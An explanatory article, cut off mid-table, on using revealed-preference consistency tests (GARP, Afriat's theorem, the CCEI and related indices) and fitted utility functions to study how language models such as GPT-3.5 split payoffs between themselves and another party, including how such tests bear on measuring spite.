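# Consistency tests and fitted utility functions for language models' allocation choices

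## What can be inferred from a model's choices between payoffs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a decision when asked for one. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have used this to study how the models trade a payoff for themselves against a payoff for someone else, an old question in laboratory experiments. A typical prompt gives the model 100 points to divide between itself and another person. Each point it keeps returns 0.8 dollars to the model, and each point it gives away returns 0.2 dollars to the other person.

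Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave 25 such rounds in a row to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then ran ChatGPT, and changed the exchange rates every round. The rates above come from a question they used to check that the model understood the task. In the answer they print, the model kept 80 points, worth 64 dollars, and gave the other person 20, worth 4 dollars.

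That answer is an allocation choice: a choice among options that each give a payoff to the chooser and a payoff to someone else. Written as (own, other), the model chose (64, 4). The options on offer make up the menu. This menu is also a budget line, because it comes from dividing a fixed number of points between two payoffs at stated rates, much as a shopper divides a fixed sum between two goods. It runs from (80, 0) to (0, 20), and every dollar for the other person costs the chooser four:

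own + 4 × other = 80

A model that chooses (64, 4) passes over every other point on the line, including (80, 0), (72, 2) and (40, 10), and every point below the line, such as (60, 4). The ranking implied by what a chooser takes over other available options is its revealed preference. The choice gives no direct information about (70, 8), which was not available because it lies above the line. Revealed preference also ignores the reasons a chooser gives. This is useful here because the model's explanation doesn't fit its choice. It said it had kept most of the points to maximize its own return, but keeping all 100 would have returned 80 dollars instead of 64.

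A utility function expresses such a ranking as a formula that always gives the chosen option the highest score. In a second printed answer, the model had to pick between (40, 10) and (72, 2) and took (40, 10), citing fairness. A formula that counts only the chooser's own payoff gets both this answer and the first one wrong. A formula that takes the smaller of the chooser's payoff and sixteen times the other's gets both right. It scores (64, 4) at 64, (40, 10) at 40 and (72, 2) at 32, and (64, 4) is the highest-scoring point on the whole line. This fit doesn't show that GPT-3.5 cares about the number sixteen, because many other formulas fit the same two answers and all of them are summaries of choices.

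Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write in *What Do LLMs Want?* that models "don't actually want anything", and they use "want" as shorthand for an orderly description of how models respond to incentives, norms and context. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in one country or another, and fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fit. The models were then given writing tasks and told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, about what chance would give. By comparison, work written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 percent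 of comparisons with work from the same prompt without it. A ranking can therefore summarize one kind of choice very well and have no detectable influence on another kind of behavior, though this experiment tested only effort at writing and leaves open whether the rankings would carry over to other choices.

### Points that nobody pays out

In an experiment with people, "own payoff" is usually money. Chen and colleagues also ran their tasks on 347 people, paid each of them 6 dollars for taking part, and drew one in thirty for a bonus that could depend on a decision they had made. For the model, "own payoff" was a number in the prompt next to the word "yourself". The model received nothing, and the other person did not exist.

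Studies also differ in who "yourself" refers to. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to act as a human decision maker matched with an anonymous stranger, and to answer in every round so that it would not reply that an AI cannot make decisions. In one of Cook and colleagues' prompts, the model is told to divide the pot "between us", so the other party is the user, whom developers have trained the model to please, and generosity could be deference. Some models in that study also recognized the game and cited the academic literature on it when explaining their offers, so an even split may be a remembered textbook result. A fitted weight on the other's payoff therefore describes how a model responds to numbers attached to parties in a text. Prompts with imaginary dollars cannot show whether it would respond the same way to real gains and losses.

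Language models do have one advantage over human subjects, which is that a researcher can give the same model the same prompt as often as the budget allows, with no memory of the previous attempt. The answers may differ. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one at random, with higher scores making a token likelier. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write out the rule. If token *i* has score *uᵢ*, its probability is

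P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that the researcher can often control. Say that a model must reply "A" or "B", that the score of "A" is higher by 1, and that no other token has a real chance. At temperature 1 it answers "A" about 73 percent of the time, and at temperature 0.5 about 88 percent. As the temperature approaches zero it answers "A" every time, and a near tie then looks exactly like a firm preference. Buchanan and Foster point out that the rule is mathematically identical to a random-utility model, the economists' standard device for choosers who take the better option more often, but not always. Their own experiments concern financial risk and force a one-token answer. When a model writes out its reasoning first, chance enters at every token along the way, and the final answer can vary for reasons that the last scores do not show.

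Chen and colleagues ran each set of 25 rounds 100 times at temperature 0, then did the same at 0.5 and 1. The share of replies with no usable answer rose to 4.7 percent at 0.5 and 9.8 percent at 1, and they excluded those replies. The 100 runs are repeated draws from a single system, not 100 separate subjects, and their spread depends partly on the temperature the experimenter sets.

### Two definitions of spite

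*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, meaning one held for its own sake. It calls an agent spiteful even if the agent has that preference only in certain circumstances. It counts three forms of spite: a general wish to thwart others, vengefulness toward those who seem to have done wrong, and spite toward a particular group.

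Payoffs can test something narrower, a negative weight on the other's payoff. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) traces the idea to a model by Levine, which adds other people's payoffs, each multiplied by a weight, to the chooser's own. With one other party the formula is

U = own + w × other

and spite is the case where *w* is below zero. In choices this means giving up something of one's own to lower the other's payoff, even when already ahead.

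The qualification about being ahead matters because other motives can produce the same choice. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models for envy-like choices, using a menu that illustrates this. The table below lists the menu's four options in the left column and scores them for a selfish chooser, who counts only its own points; an envious one, who also subtracts a point for every point by which it is behind; and a spiteful one with a weight of −1.

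| Option (own, other) | Selfish | Envious | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | **5** | 3 | −2 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | **4** | 3 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (−1, −6) | −1 | −1 | **5** |

The selfish chooser takes (5, 7) even though the other gets more. The envious chooser gives up a point to avoid being behind, then stops at (4, 1) because it is already ahead and would only lose points by going further. Only the spiteful chooser gives up more points to lower the other's score further. A choice of (4, 1) is therefore weak evidence of spite, though it lowers the other's score by six points. Ramamoorthy and colleagues score how far a choice lowers the other's points within the range of the menu, and (4, 1) already gets 0.46 out of 1. They report this score separately from measures of the model's own points and of the gap, which helps, but envy alone could produce a middling score.

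A choice that harms someone else without lowering the chooser's own payoff is also ambiguous. A selfish chooser is indifferent between (5, 5) and (5, 1), and may pick (5, 1) because it came first in the list. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) uses a weak definition of spite that covers exactly this situation, in which agents maximize their own payoff and lower other people's only when doing so doesn't reduce their own. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) criticizes many human experiments on related grounds, because participants could often harm others without giving anything up, or could only choose between harming and doing nothing. In its own game, a participant could give up one point to either lower or raise a partner's total by three. If both start with 10 points, choosing (9, 7) over (10, 10)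 lowers the chooser's own payoff, and envy cannot explain it because neither was behind.

A choice that harms the partner could be retaliation if the partner had taken something earlier. Watson and colleagues separate spite from punishment by motive. Punishment uses harm to change what the target does next, while for spite the harm is the goal. The payoffs in a menu are the same in both cases, so experimenters usually address the ambiguity by using a single decision, an anonymous partner with no history, and no later round in which a deterrent could work.

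Testing a model with an anonymous partner who has done nothing can miss some kinds of spite. Macé and colleagues count vengeful and group-specific spite as spite, but such a partner gives a model no reason to show either. A model with a fitted weight of zero in this test could still be harsh toward anyone it takes for a wrongdoer. Conversely, a fitted weight can be negative without any terminal preference behind it. Ramamoorthy and colleagues told their models that they were in a 100-point evaluation alongside a peer, and whether they were leading or lagging. Under those instructions, a model might cut the peer's points simply because it thinks the task is to win.

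Interest in measuring spite comes largely from research on conflict between AI systems. Macé and colleagues argue that a spiteful agent is less likely to settle because it values the other side's losses, which makes a destructive conflict less bad for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that competitive training among many agents could select for such dispositions. Taylor wrote *Measurement Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent astronomical-scale suffering, and it lists spite and vengefulness among the properties to track.

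### Four conditions for a stable spite parameter

Fitting software will return a value of *w* for almost any set of choices. That value is a stable spite parameter only if the choices are consistent with one another, the menus are sufficient to identify it, it predicts choices left out of the fit, and it stays the same when the wording, role or task changes.

A model's choices should be checked for consistency before fitting a utility function to them. A model that picks one option over another in one menu, and the reverse in the next, has no ranking for a formula to summarize. Economists have an exact test of consistency for choices on budget lines, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Chen and colleagues fitted parameters only to runs that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on an index based on GARP. A chooser that always keeps everything passes easily, so passing is not evidence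 of spite or kindness.

A menu identifies a parameter when different values of the parameter would lead to different choices, and the menu in the table does this only coarsely. Any weight between zero and −1/6 leads to (5, 7), the selfish choice, and any weight from there to −2/3 leads to (4, 1), which is also the envious choice. The budget line with which Chen and colleagues tested the model is less informative still. A chooser with a weight of zero and a chooser with a weight of −1 both keep all 100 points, so indifference to the other person can't be distinguished from hostility with any amount of data from such lines. Fitting the two formulas that economists most often use for allocation choices, those of Fehr and Schmidt and of Charness and Rabin, requires still more informative menus, because they allow one weight when the chooser is ahead and another when it is behind.

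Prediction guards against formulas tailored to the answers they are meant to explain. The formula containing the sixteen reproduces two answers perfectly, but it also implies that the model would keep 94 of its 100 points at equal exchange rates, and a third answer could contradict it. The usual procedure is to fit a formula on some of the choices and forecast the rest. Zhou and Ackerman required 85 percent accuracy before they would use a ranking. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also apply a harder test, which is whether a model fitted to choices in one game predicts choices in a different one.

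Constancy is the most demanding condition. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* treats stability across payoff-equivalent descriptions as the core of constancy. "Each point returns 0.8 dollars" and "every 1.25 points return 1 dollar" describe the same budget line, so a model with a preference over payoffs should choose the same way under both. Changes of role and task are less clear-cut, because a model may have good reason to choose differently when advising a player than when playing, and people's generosity also varies with the occasion. Taylor nonetheless speaks of a preference only where a system pursues the same consequence across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training.

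None of the four has an agreed cutoff, and for constancy the size of a shift means little by itself. If a weight moves from −0.30 to −0.35 when the prompt changes, and other models' weights are near zero, one number still describes the model fairly well. If it moves from −0.30 to +0.20, whether the model looks spiteful depends on the prompt.

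## How the consistency test works

Economists check whether choices on budget lines are consistent by comparing what each choice cost with what the chooser's other choices would have cost at the same prices. The price of a payoff is the number of points one unit of it uses. Chen and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's understanding with a question in which the prices were (1.25, 5), with the price of the chooser's own payoff first. The model chose (64, 4), which cost 64 × 1.25 + 4 × 5 = 100 points, its whole budget.

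### Two choices that contradict each other

Suppose a chooser has 100 points to spend in each round. At prices of (1, 2) it takes (20, 40), and at prices of (2, 1) it takes (40, 20). The table shows what each choice costs at both sets of prices, with the chooser's actual spending in bold.

| | Cost of (20, 40) | Cost of (40, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1, 2) | **100** | 80 |
| At prices (2, 1) | 80 | **100** |

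A choice is *directly revealed preferred* to every option that would have cost the same or less in that round. The preference is *strict* if the option would have cost less. A chooser may be indifferent between the choice and an option that costs the same, but one who passes over a cheaper option could have taken it and spent the remaining points on more of both payoffs.

Here the chooser took (20, 40) when (40, 20) would have left 20 points over, and took (40, 20) when (20, 40) would have left 20 points over. Each choice is strictly preferred to the other, so no formula can score each one higher than the other.

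This chooser gives more when giving costs more. At prices of (1, 2), a unit for the other person costs as much as two units for the chooser, and the other person gets 40. At (2, 1), it costs only as much as half a unit for the chooser, and the other person gets 20. Giving more at the higher price can be consistent, as with (60, 20) at (1, 2) and (45, 10) at (2, 1), because a change in prices can also leave the chooser richer or poorer. In the example, the two budget lines cross at (33⅓, 33⅓), and the choices contradict each other because each lies on the part of its budget line that runs below the other line.

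### Chains and the GARP condition

A chain of comparisons can rank two options that were never available together. For example, a chooser with 100 points to spend in each round might pick A = (60, 20) at prices of (1, 2), B = (40, 20) at (2, 1) and C = (10, 70) at (3, 1). C would have cost 150 points when the chooser took A, and A would have cost 200 when it took C, so neither choice compares A and C directly. But B would have cost only 80 when the chooser took A, so A is preferred to B, and C would have cost only 90 when it took B, so B is preferred to C. A is therefore *indirectly revealed preferred* to C.

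GARP requires that whenever X is revealed preferred to Y, directly or through a chain of any length, Y is not strictly directly revealed preferred to X. In other words, the chooser must not have taken Y when X was available with points to spare. The choices A, B and C pass, and the pair in the table fails.

The test allows ties. A chooser who wants the largest total and faces prices of (1, 1) can take (100, 0) in one round and (0, 100) in the next. An older condition, the strong axiom of revealed preference, counts this as a violation. Polisson and Quah (2024) recount in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* that Afriat introduced the more lenient condition in 1967 as "cyclical consistency", and that the name GARP comes from Varian's 1982 work.

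A short program can run the test on any number of rounds. It builds a comparison matrix like the table above, with a row for each round's prices and a column for each choice, and marks every cell where the cost is no higher than the chooser's actual spending in that row. It separately records the cells where the cost is strictly lower. If the matrix has marks for X over Y and Y over Z, the program adds one for X over Z, and it repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The result is the transitive closure. The standard method, Warshall's algorithm, goes once through every combination of three rounds, which takes 15,625 steps for 25 rounds. The choices fail the test if the program then finds any strict reversal, which is a pair where X has a mark over Y but Y was strictly preferred to X.

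Chen and colleagues cite a 1958 result by Rose which implies that, when there are only two payoffs, data that fail the test always contain two choices that are directly revealed preferred to each other. When a third person's payoff is added, a failure can depend on a longer chain of choices alone.

### Afriat's theorem

Chen and colleagues state the theorem in Varian's form, in which choices from budget lines pass GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains them. A utility function explains the choices if no option within the budget scores higher than the one chosen. Continuous means that the score has no jumps, and strictly increasing means that more of either payoff raises it. Concave means that an option halfway between two others scores at least the average of their scores.

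One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If such a function exists, the score never rises along a chain of revealed preferences. An option that would have left points over must score strictly less than the choice, because the chooser could have used those points to improve on that option. A chain that ended in a strict reversal would require a choice to score higher than itself, so no such chain can exist.

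The other direction is a recipe for building the function. It requires a score *u* and a positive rate *λ* for each choice, such that for every pair of choices *i* and *j*

uⱼ ≤ uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of j at i's prices − cost of i at i's prices)

Afriat proved that such numbers exist whenever GARP holds. For A, B and C, scores of 30, 10 and 0 with all rates equal to 1 will do. Each choice contributes one expression, and the utility function is the smallest of the three:

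U(own, other) = min(own + 2 × other − 70, 2 × own + other − 90, 3 × own + other − 100)

On the budget line where the chooser took A, own + 2 × other always equals 100, so the first expression is always 30 and no point on the line can score more than A's 30. Similarly, B's score of 10 and C's score of 0 are the highest possible on their lines. The recipe has no solution for the contradictory pair because it would require (20, 40) to score both less than and more than (40, 20).

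Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the resulting function is not unique. With the other numbers unchanged, A's score could be anything from 30 to 50. The untried option (35, 60) ranks above A if that score is 30 and below A if it is 50. Passing GARP shows that some ranking fits the choices, but not how much one payoff counts relative to the other. The function can even have the wrong sign for the other person's payoff, because a spiteful chooser who keeps every point on every line also passes, with a function that rises with that payoff.

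### Measuring how far choices are from passing

GARP is all or nothing, and one slip in 25 rounds can fail a chooser. Afriat's remedy was the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which is based on shrinking every budget by the same proportion until the violations vanish. Write pᵢ · xⱼ for the cost of choice *j* at the prices of round *i*, and pick a number *e* between 0 and 1. Choice *i* is directly revealed preferred to choice *j* at level *e* only if

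pᵢ · xⱼ ≤ e × (pᵢ · xᵢ)

and the preference is strict if the left side is smaller. The rest of the GARP test is unchanged. The CCEI is the supremum of the values of *e* at which the choices pass, in effect the largest such value, and a program finds it by repeatedly halving the interval in which it must lie. In the worked example, a level of 0.9 shrinks both budgets to 90 points. Each choice would still have cost only 80 in the other round, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the budgets are 80 points, the strict preferences become ties and the choices pass. The CCEI is 0.80.

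Polisson and Quah explain that a score of 0.95 means some well-behaved utility function gives every choice at least as much utility as any option that was more than 5 percent cheaper. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, described the shortfall from 1 as income the consumer wastes, and many empirical papers have repeated this. In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) objects that waste implies a goal the consumer could have reached for less, and that no utility function defines this goal when the choices fail GARP.

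Another of his objections applies more directly to comparisons between choosers. He describes two shoppers who switch between a taste for spending nine tenths of the budget on one good and a taste for spending nine tenths on the other. One shopper departs from its usual taste in one round out of ten and the other in five, but both have a CCEI of 0.80. This is because the index depends on the size of the cut needed to remove the contradictions, not on their number.

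The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another. For Echenique's two shoppers it is 0.9 and 0.5. However, it does not measure the size of a violation. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, give an example of two shoppers with 10 dollars to spend, each of whom makes two contradictory purchases. The smallest price difference that must be disregarded to remove the contradiction is 2 dollars for one shopper and 1 dollar for the other, yet both have the same Houtman-Maks score.

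The money pump index, from Echenique, Lee and Shum's *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, uses prices and quantities to calculate how much an imaginary trader could gain from a chooser's inconsistent choices. In the worked example, the trader buys (40, 20) at prices of (1, 2) for 80 points and sells it to the chooser at (2, 1) for 100. It also buys (20, 40) at (2, 1) for 80 and sells it at (1, 2) for 100. The profit is 40 points, or 20 percent of the 200 that the chooser spends. For a longer cycle, the trader's gain is the sum of its profits on each bundle in the cycle.

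Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead weight each comparison by the price difference between its two options. They find the set of comparisons with the smallest total weight that can be deleted to remove every cycle, then divide that weight by total spending. The result, the minimum cost index, reflects both the number and the size of violations. In the worked example, deleting either comparison removes the cycle. Each has a weight of 20 points and total spending is 200, so the index is 0.1.

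| Index | What it measures | Worked example | Score if consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | Largest share of the budgets at which choices pass | 0.80 | 1 |
| Houtman-Maks | Largest share of choices that fit together | 0.50 | 1 |
| Money pump | Trader's profit as a share of spending | 0.20 | 0 |
| Minimum cost | Cheapest deletions as a share of spending | 0.10 | 0 |

The CCEI is the most common of the four, mainly because it is easy to compute. Echenique and colleagues count about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles among 26 purchases, which is too many to compute the money pump cost of each.

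When a cycle contains an exact tie, even the smallest cut in the budgets removes the tie and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 1 although GARP fails. Echenique and colleagues construct three choices with a CCEI of 1 and a money pump index arbitrarily close to 1. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) finds that many standard indices can give a perfect score to choices that no well-behaved utility function explains, though it shows that the indices are accurate in a looser sense. Andrews proves that experimenters can avoid the problem with the CCEI by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided that each choice depends only on its own round and uses the whole budget.

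None of the indices identifies the cause of a failure. Suppose that a chooser wants the largest total payoff but mistakes the more expensive good for the cheaper one. It would take (0, 50) at prices of (1, 2) and (50, 0) at (2, 1), and its CCEI would be 0.50. It would fail because it misunderstood the task, even though its aim was stable.

### When random choosers would fail

Choices on some sets of budget lines can't violate GARP. If a chooser faces one line a hundred times and gives a hundred different answers, every answer uses the same budget, so no preference is strict and GARP holds. Lines with the same exchange rate but different budgets can't produce a violation either, because a choice on the higher line was never available on the lower one. The ordinary dictator game, where one person divides a sum one for one with a stranger who has no say, therefore can't test consistency, however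 often people play it.

Lines that cross may still provide a weak test. In the worked example, a chooser who picks a point at random on each line fails only if both points fall on the lower stretches. Each lower stretch is a third of its line, so the chance of failing is one in nine.

The Bronars test, proposed by Stephen Bronars in 1987, measures a consistency test's power as the share of simulated choosers who violate GARP when they pick uniformly at random along each budget line. Power grows with the number of lines and with how often they cross.

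In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied these tools to giving. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student, with each token worth between one and four points depending on who received it. Most students faced eight budget lines, and one session of 34 students faced eleven. The experimenters then picked one of each student's decisions at random and paid it out at 10 cents a point. Of 50,000 simulated random choosers, 78.1 percent failed the consistency test with eight lines and 94.7 percent with eleven.

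The students did far better, with only 18 of the 176 violating any of the revealed preference axioms. Of those 18, 14 had a CCEI of 1 because a tiny change in one choice would have removed the violation, and three scored below 0.95. Andreoni and Miller concluded that economists could describe altruism with the same utility functions they use for ordinary goods. They also checked whether the lines were a demanding test given how people really choose, since someone who always chooses the end of a line is unlikely to contradict themselves. They built artificial subjects by drawing each choice from the students' answers to the same question, and 76.4 percent of these failed with eight lines and 85.7 percent with eleven. This makes it harder to attribute the students' consistency to easy questions.

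Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, set a much harder test. Their 76 students at Berkeley each faced 50 budget lines drawn at random by a computer, and clicked a point on a graph to divide tokens with another student. All but eight violated GARP, compared with a tenth of Andreoni and Miller's students. This doesn't show that the Berkeley students were less consistent, because more lines give more opportunities for contradiction. Fifty-four of them had a CCEI above 0.90 and 41 above 0.95. All 25,000 simulated random choosers violated GARP on 50 lines, with an average CCEI of 0.60, and only 12 reached 0.90. The 2007 journal version of *Individual Preferences for Giving* adds an experiment with payoffs for three people, where chains of comparisons matter.

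A CCEI means little without the list of budget lines used to measure it. In the same simulation, random choosers averaged 0.91 when they faced only eight random lines. Fisman and colleagues therefore rescaled each score so that the random choosers' average becomes 0 and perfect consistency becomes 1. On that scale, a CCEI of 0.95 becomes about 0.88 with 50 lines but only 0.44 with eight.

Dean and Martin found a similar gap in the grocery purchases of 977 households. Deleting comparisons worth 0.16 percent of spending would have made the average household consistent, but the figure for simulated random shoppers was only 0.45 percent. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) builds this comparison into a statistical test, with random behavior as the hypothesis to reject and approximate utility maximization as the alternative. The burden of proof is therefore on the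 claim of consistency.

The usual threshold of 0.95 does not adjust for any of this. Varian suggested it "perhaps for sentimental reasons", presumably alluding to the 95 percent confidence level in statistics. Andreoni and Miller adopted it because the CCEI has no natural cutoff, and Chen and colleagues applied it to language models, whose scores are often close to 1. A score above 0.95 is good evidence of consistency only when random choosers rarely score that high on the same lines.

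### Fixed rules that pass

A high score, even on a demanding set of budget lines, does not show how the chooser made its choices, because some simple rules score perfectly on any set of lines. The table gives three such rules, with their choices at the prices in the worked example.

| Rule | Choice at (1, 2) | Choice at (2, 1) | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep everything | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | own |
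| Always make the payoffs equal | (33⅓, 33⅓) | (33⅓, 33⅓) | smaller of own and other |
| Always give half the points | (50, 25) | (25, 50) | own × other |

Keeping every point maximizes the chooser's own payoff. Equalizing the payoffs maximizes the smaller of the two, because any move along the line from the equal point reduces one of them. Giving away half the points maximizes the product of the two payoffs. That product is the number of points kept times the number given away, divided by both prices. The prices are fixed within a round, and two numbers that add up to 100 have the largest product when both are 50. Other fixed splits also maximize a utility function. For example, a chooser who always keeps 70 points and gives away 30 acts as if it maximized own⁰·⁷ × other⁰·³.

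Equalizing payoffs requires the exchange rates and some arithmetic, but giving half the points requires neither. A program that printed "50" in response to any question about 100 points would have a CCEI of exactly 1 on any set of lines.

People often follow such rules too. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, 40 students always kept everything, 25 always equalized the payoffs and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever got more points from them. Together they made up 43 percent of the students. In the experiment by Fisman and colleagues, the eight students with no violations all kept everything every time. A perfect score can thus come from the simplest behavior in the sample, while someone who balances the two payoffs afresh in each of 50 rounds will probably make at least one inconsistent choice and score lower.

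Andrews proposes penalizing language models in training by 1 minus the CCEI of their choices. He stresses that a consistent model could still have terrible objectives and that the penalty can only complement other training signals. On giving tasks, a model could also reduce the penalty to zero by always splitting the points in half, without learning to compare payoffs. A utility function can explain choices exactly only if they are consistent, but consistency does not show that the chooser is weighing anything.

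## How consistent language models' allocations have been

In 2023 Chen and colleagues published the first GARP test of a language model. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo divide 100 points in four kinds of choice: between payoffs to self and other, between two assets of which only one would pay out, between a payment today and one in a month, and between meat and tomatoes. For each kind, the model completed 100 runs of 25 randomly drawn budget lines, making 10,000 choices in all. The test was demanding, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP on these lines.

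| | Risk | Time | Self and other | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no violation, out of 100 | 95 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
| Mean CCEI, people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| with prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| with 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| Price correlation, GPT-3.5 | −0.984 | −0.966 | −0.951 | −0.992 |
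| with prices reworded | −0.053 | −0.116 | +0.267 | −0.499 |
| with 11 options | −0.589 | −0.497 | −0.519 | −0.533 |

On payoffs to self and other, 81 of the 100 runs had no violations. The mean CCEI was 0.997, which implies that the other 19 runs averaged about 0.98. People averaged 0.967 on the same task, and 0.918 across the earlier studies that Chen and colleagues collected, which covered all kinds of choice. The model was also more consistent than people on the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices.

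The price correlation is a rank correlation between the relative price of the two payoffs and the relative amounts chosen. It is −1 if the chooser always takes relatively less of a payoff as its relative price rises, and near zero if prices make no difference. Chen and colleagues added it because a model could score well on the CCEI by always choosing the same end of the budget line. On payoffs to self and other, people had a correlation of −0.681, which is weaker than the model's.

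### The same budgets in other words

The prompts behind these scores gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". Chen and colleagues then reversed the wording to "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves every budget line unchanged. On payoffs to self and other, the mean CCEI fell to 0.698, and 88 percent of runs scored below 0.9. The price correlation rose to +0.267, so the model tended to take relatively more of a payoff when its price was higher. Judging by Fisman and colleagues' simulations, a score of about 0.70 on 25 lines is probably not far from random choice. Consistency fell less in the other three kinds of choice. People also became less consistent under the new wording, but less so than the model. Chen and colleagues did not fit utility functions to the model's answers in this condition, because they could not establish that any well-behaved function described them.

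Consistency also fell when the prompt listed 11 points from the budget line and asked for the best one. The mean CCEI for payoffs to self and other dropped to 0.871, and a third of runs scored below 0.9. Part of this drop may be an artifact, because GARP assumes that the chooser could have had anything on or below the line, and a list of 11 options may leave out the point that a consistent chooser would have wanted. The missing options can't easily explain why the price correlation also weakened to −0.519, or why the model chose the ends of the line much more often.

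Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 relied on stock phrases. Writing about dividing things often includes "50-50 split" and "equal split", so the model may drift to the midpoint when the wording is unfamiliar. Writing about options often includes "all or nothing", which may favor the first or last item on a list. They present this as conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because always giving away half the points or always equalizing the payoffs would have kept the CCEI at 1. GPT-3.5 scored 0.698, so it must have departed from any fixed split by amounts that varied from round to round.

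Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 left the CCEI about the same. So did telling the model to act as a man or a woman, a young child or an elderly person, someone with an elementary school or a college education, or an Asian or African American decision maker.

### One rule for four kinds of payoff

To summarize the runs that scored at least 0.95, Chen and colleagues fitted the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

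U = (a × ownᶜ + (1 − a) × otherᶜ)^(1/c)

Here *a* is the weight on self and *c* is the curvature. A weight of 1 means pure selfishness, and a weight of 0.5 means the two payoffs count equally. The weight has to lie between 0 and 1, so the function cannot represent spite. With a curvature of 1, the chooser maximizes the weighted total of the two payoffs. With a curvature near 0, the chooser spends fixed shares of its points on the two payoffs, and at very negative values it moves toward equal payoffs.

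A utility function fitted to GPT-3.5's pooled answers had a weight on self of 0.512 and a curvature of 0.520, compared with 0.735 and 0.330 for people. At equal exchange rates, these values imply that the model keeps about 53 of its 100 points and people keep about 82. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 put more weight than people did on the other party's payoff and on the total payoff.

The functions for the other three kinds of choice rank options in the same way, so the fitted values can be compared. The weight is on the better outcome in choices about risk, today's payment in choices about time, and meat in choices about food.

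| | GPT-3.5 weight | GPT-3.5 curvature | Human weight | Human curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Self and other | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Food | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |

The human values vary a good deal, as one would expect if people weigh strangers' payoffs, delays and foods differently. GPT-3.5's values are all close to 0.5, so by this measure it traded off its own payoff against a stranger's much as it traded off meat against tomatoes.

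A simple rule produces these values. A chooser whose weight and curvature are both exactly 0.5 maximizes √own + √other, and on any budget line it divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. At the check question's rates of 0.8 and 0.2 dollars a point, it keeps 80 points and gives away 20, as GPT-3.5 did. A model could follow this rule by copying the two rates from the prompt and scaling them to add up to 100, without calculating any payoffs. It would have a CCEI of 1 and a price correlation of −1, whatever the payoffs were.

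Chen and colleagues do not propose this rule, and it doesn't fit every result. The model chose (40, 10) over (72, 2), although the square-root formula and the fitted CES function both rank (72, 2) higher. Copying the numbers from the reversed wording would equalize the payoffs, so prices would no longer affect the relative amounts. This roughly matches the results for risk and time, where the price correlations were −0.053 and −0.116. But equal payoffs would also give a CCEI of 1, so the low scores must have some further cause.

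A high CCEI could reflect a preference or just competent arithmetic, but GPT-3.5 may have needed very little of either to reach one. A chooser with a preference over payoffs should choose the same way when only the wording of the prices changes, and would probably choose differently when tomatoes replace a stranger's money. GPT-3.5's choices changed with the wording but not with the switch to tomatoes.

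### Four later models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2023 study, repeated the budget tasks on newer models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on two of the four kinds of choice, those about risk and those about payoffs to oneself and another person. The baseline followed the routine of a human experiment, with an example, comprehension questions and a hypothetical promise to pay out one randomly chosen round. Each model completed 100 runs of the 25 rounds, with one message per round and its earlier answers kept in the conversation.

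Wang and colleagues then tried putting all 25 rounds into a single prompt, and replacing the open answer with a list of 21 options spaced five points apart. The table gives the mean CCEI for payoffs to self and other.

| Model | Baseline | 25 rounds in one prompt | 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
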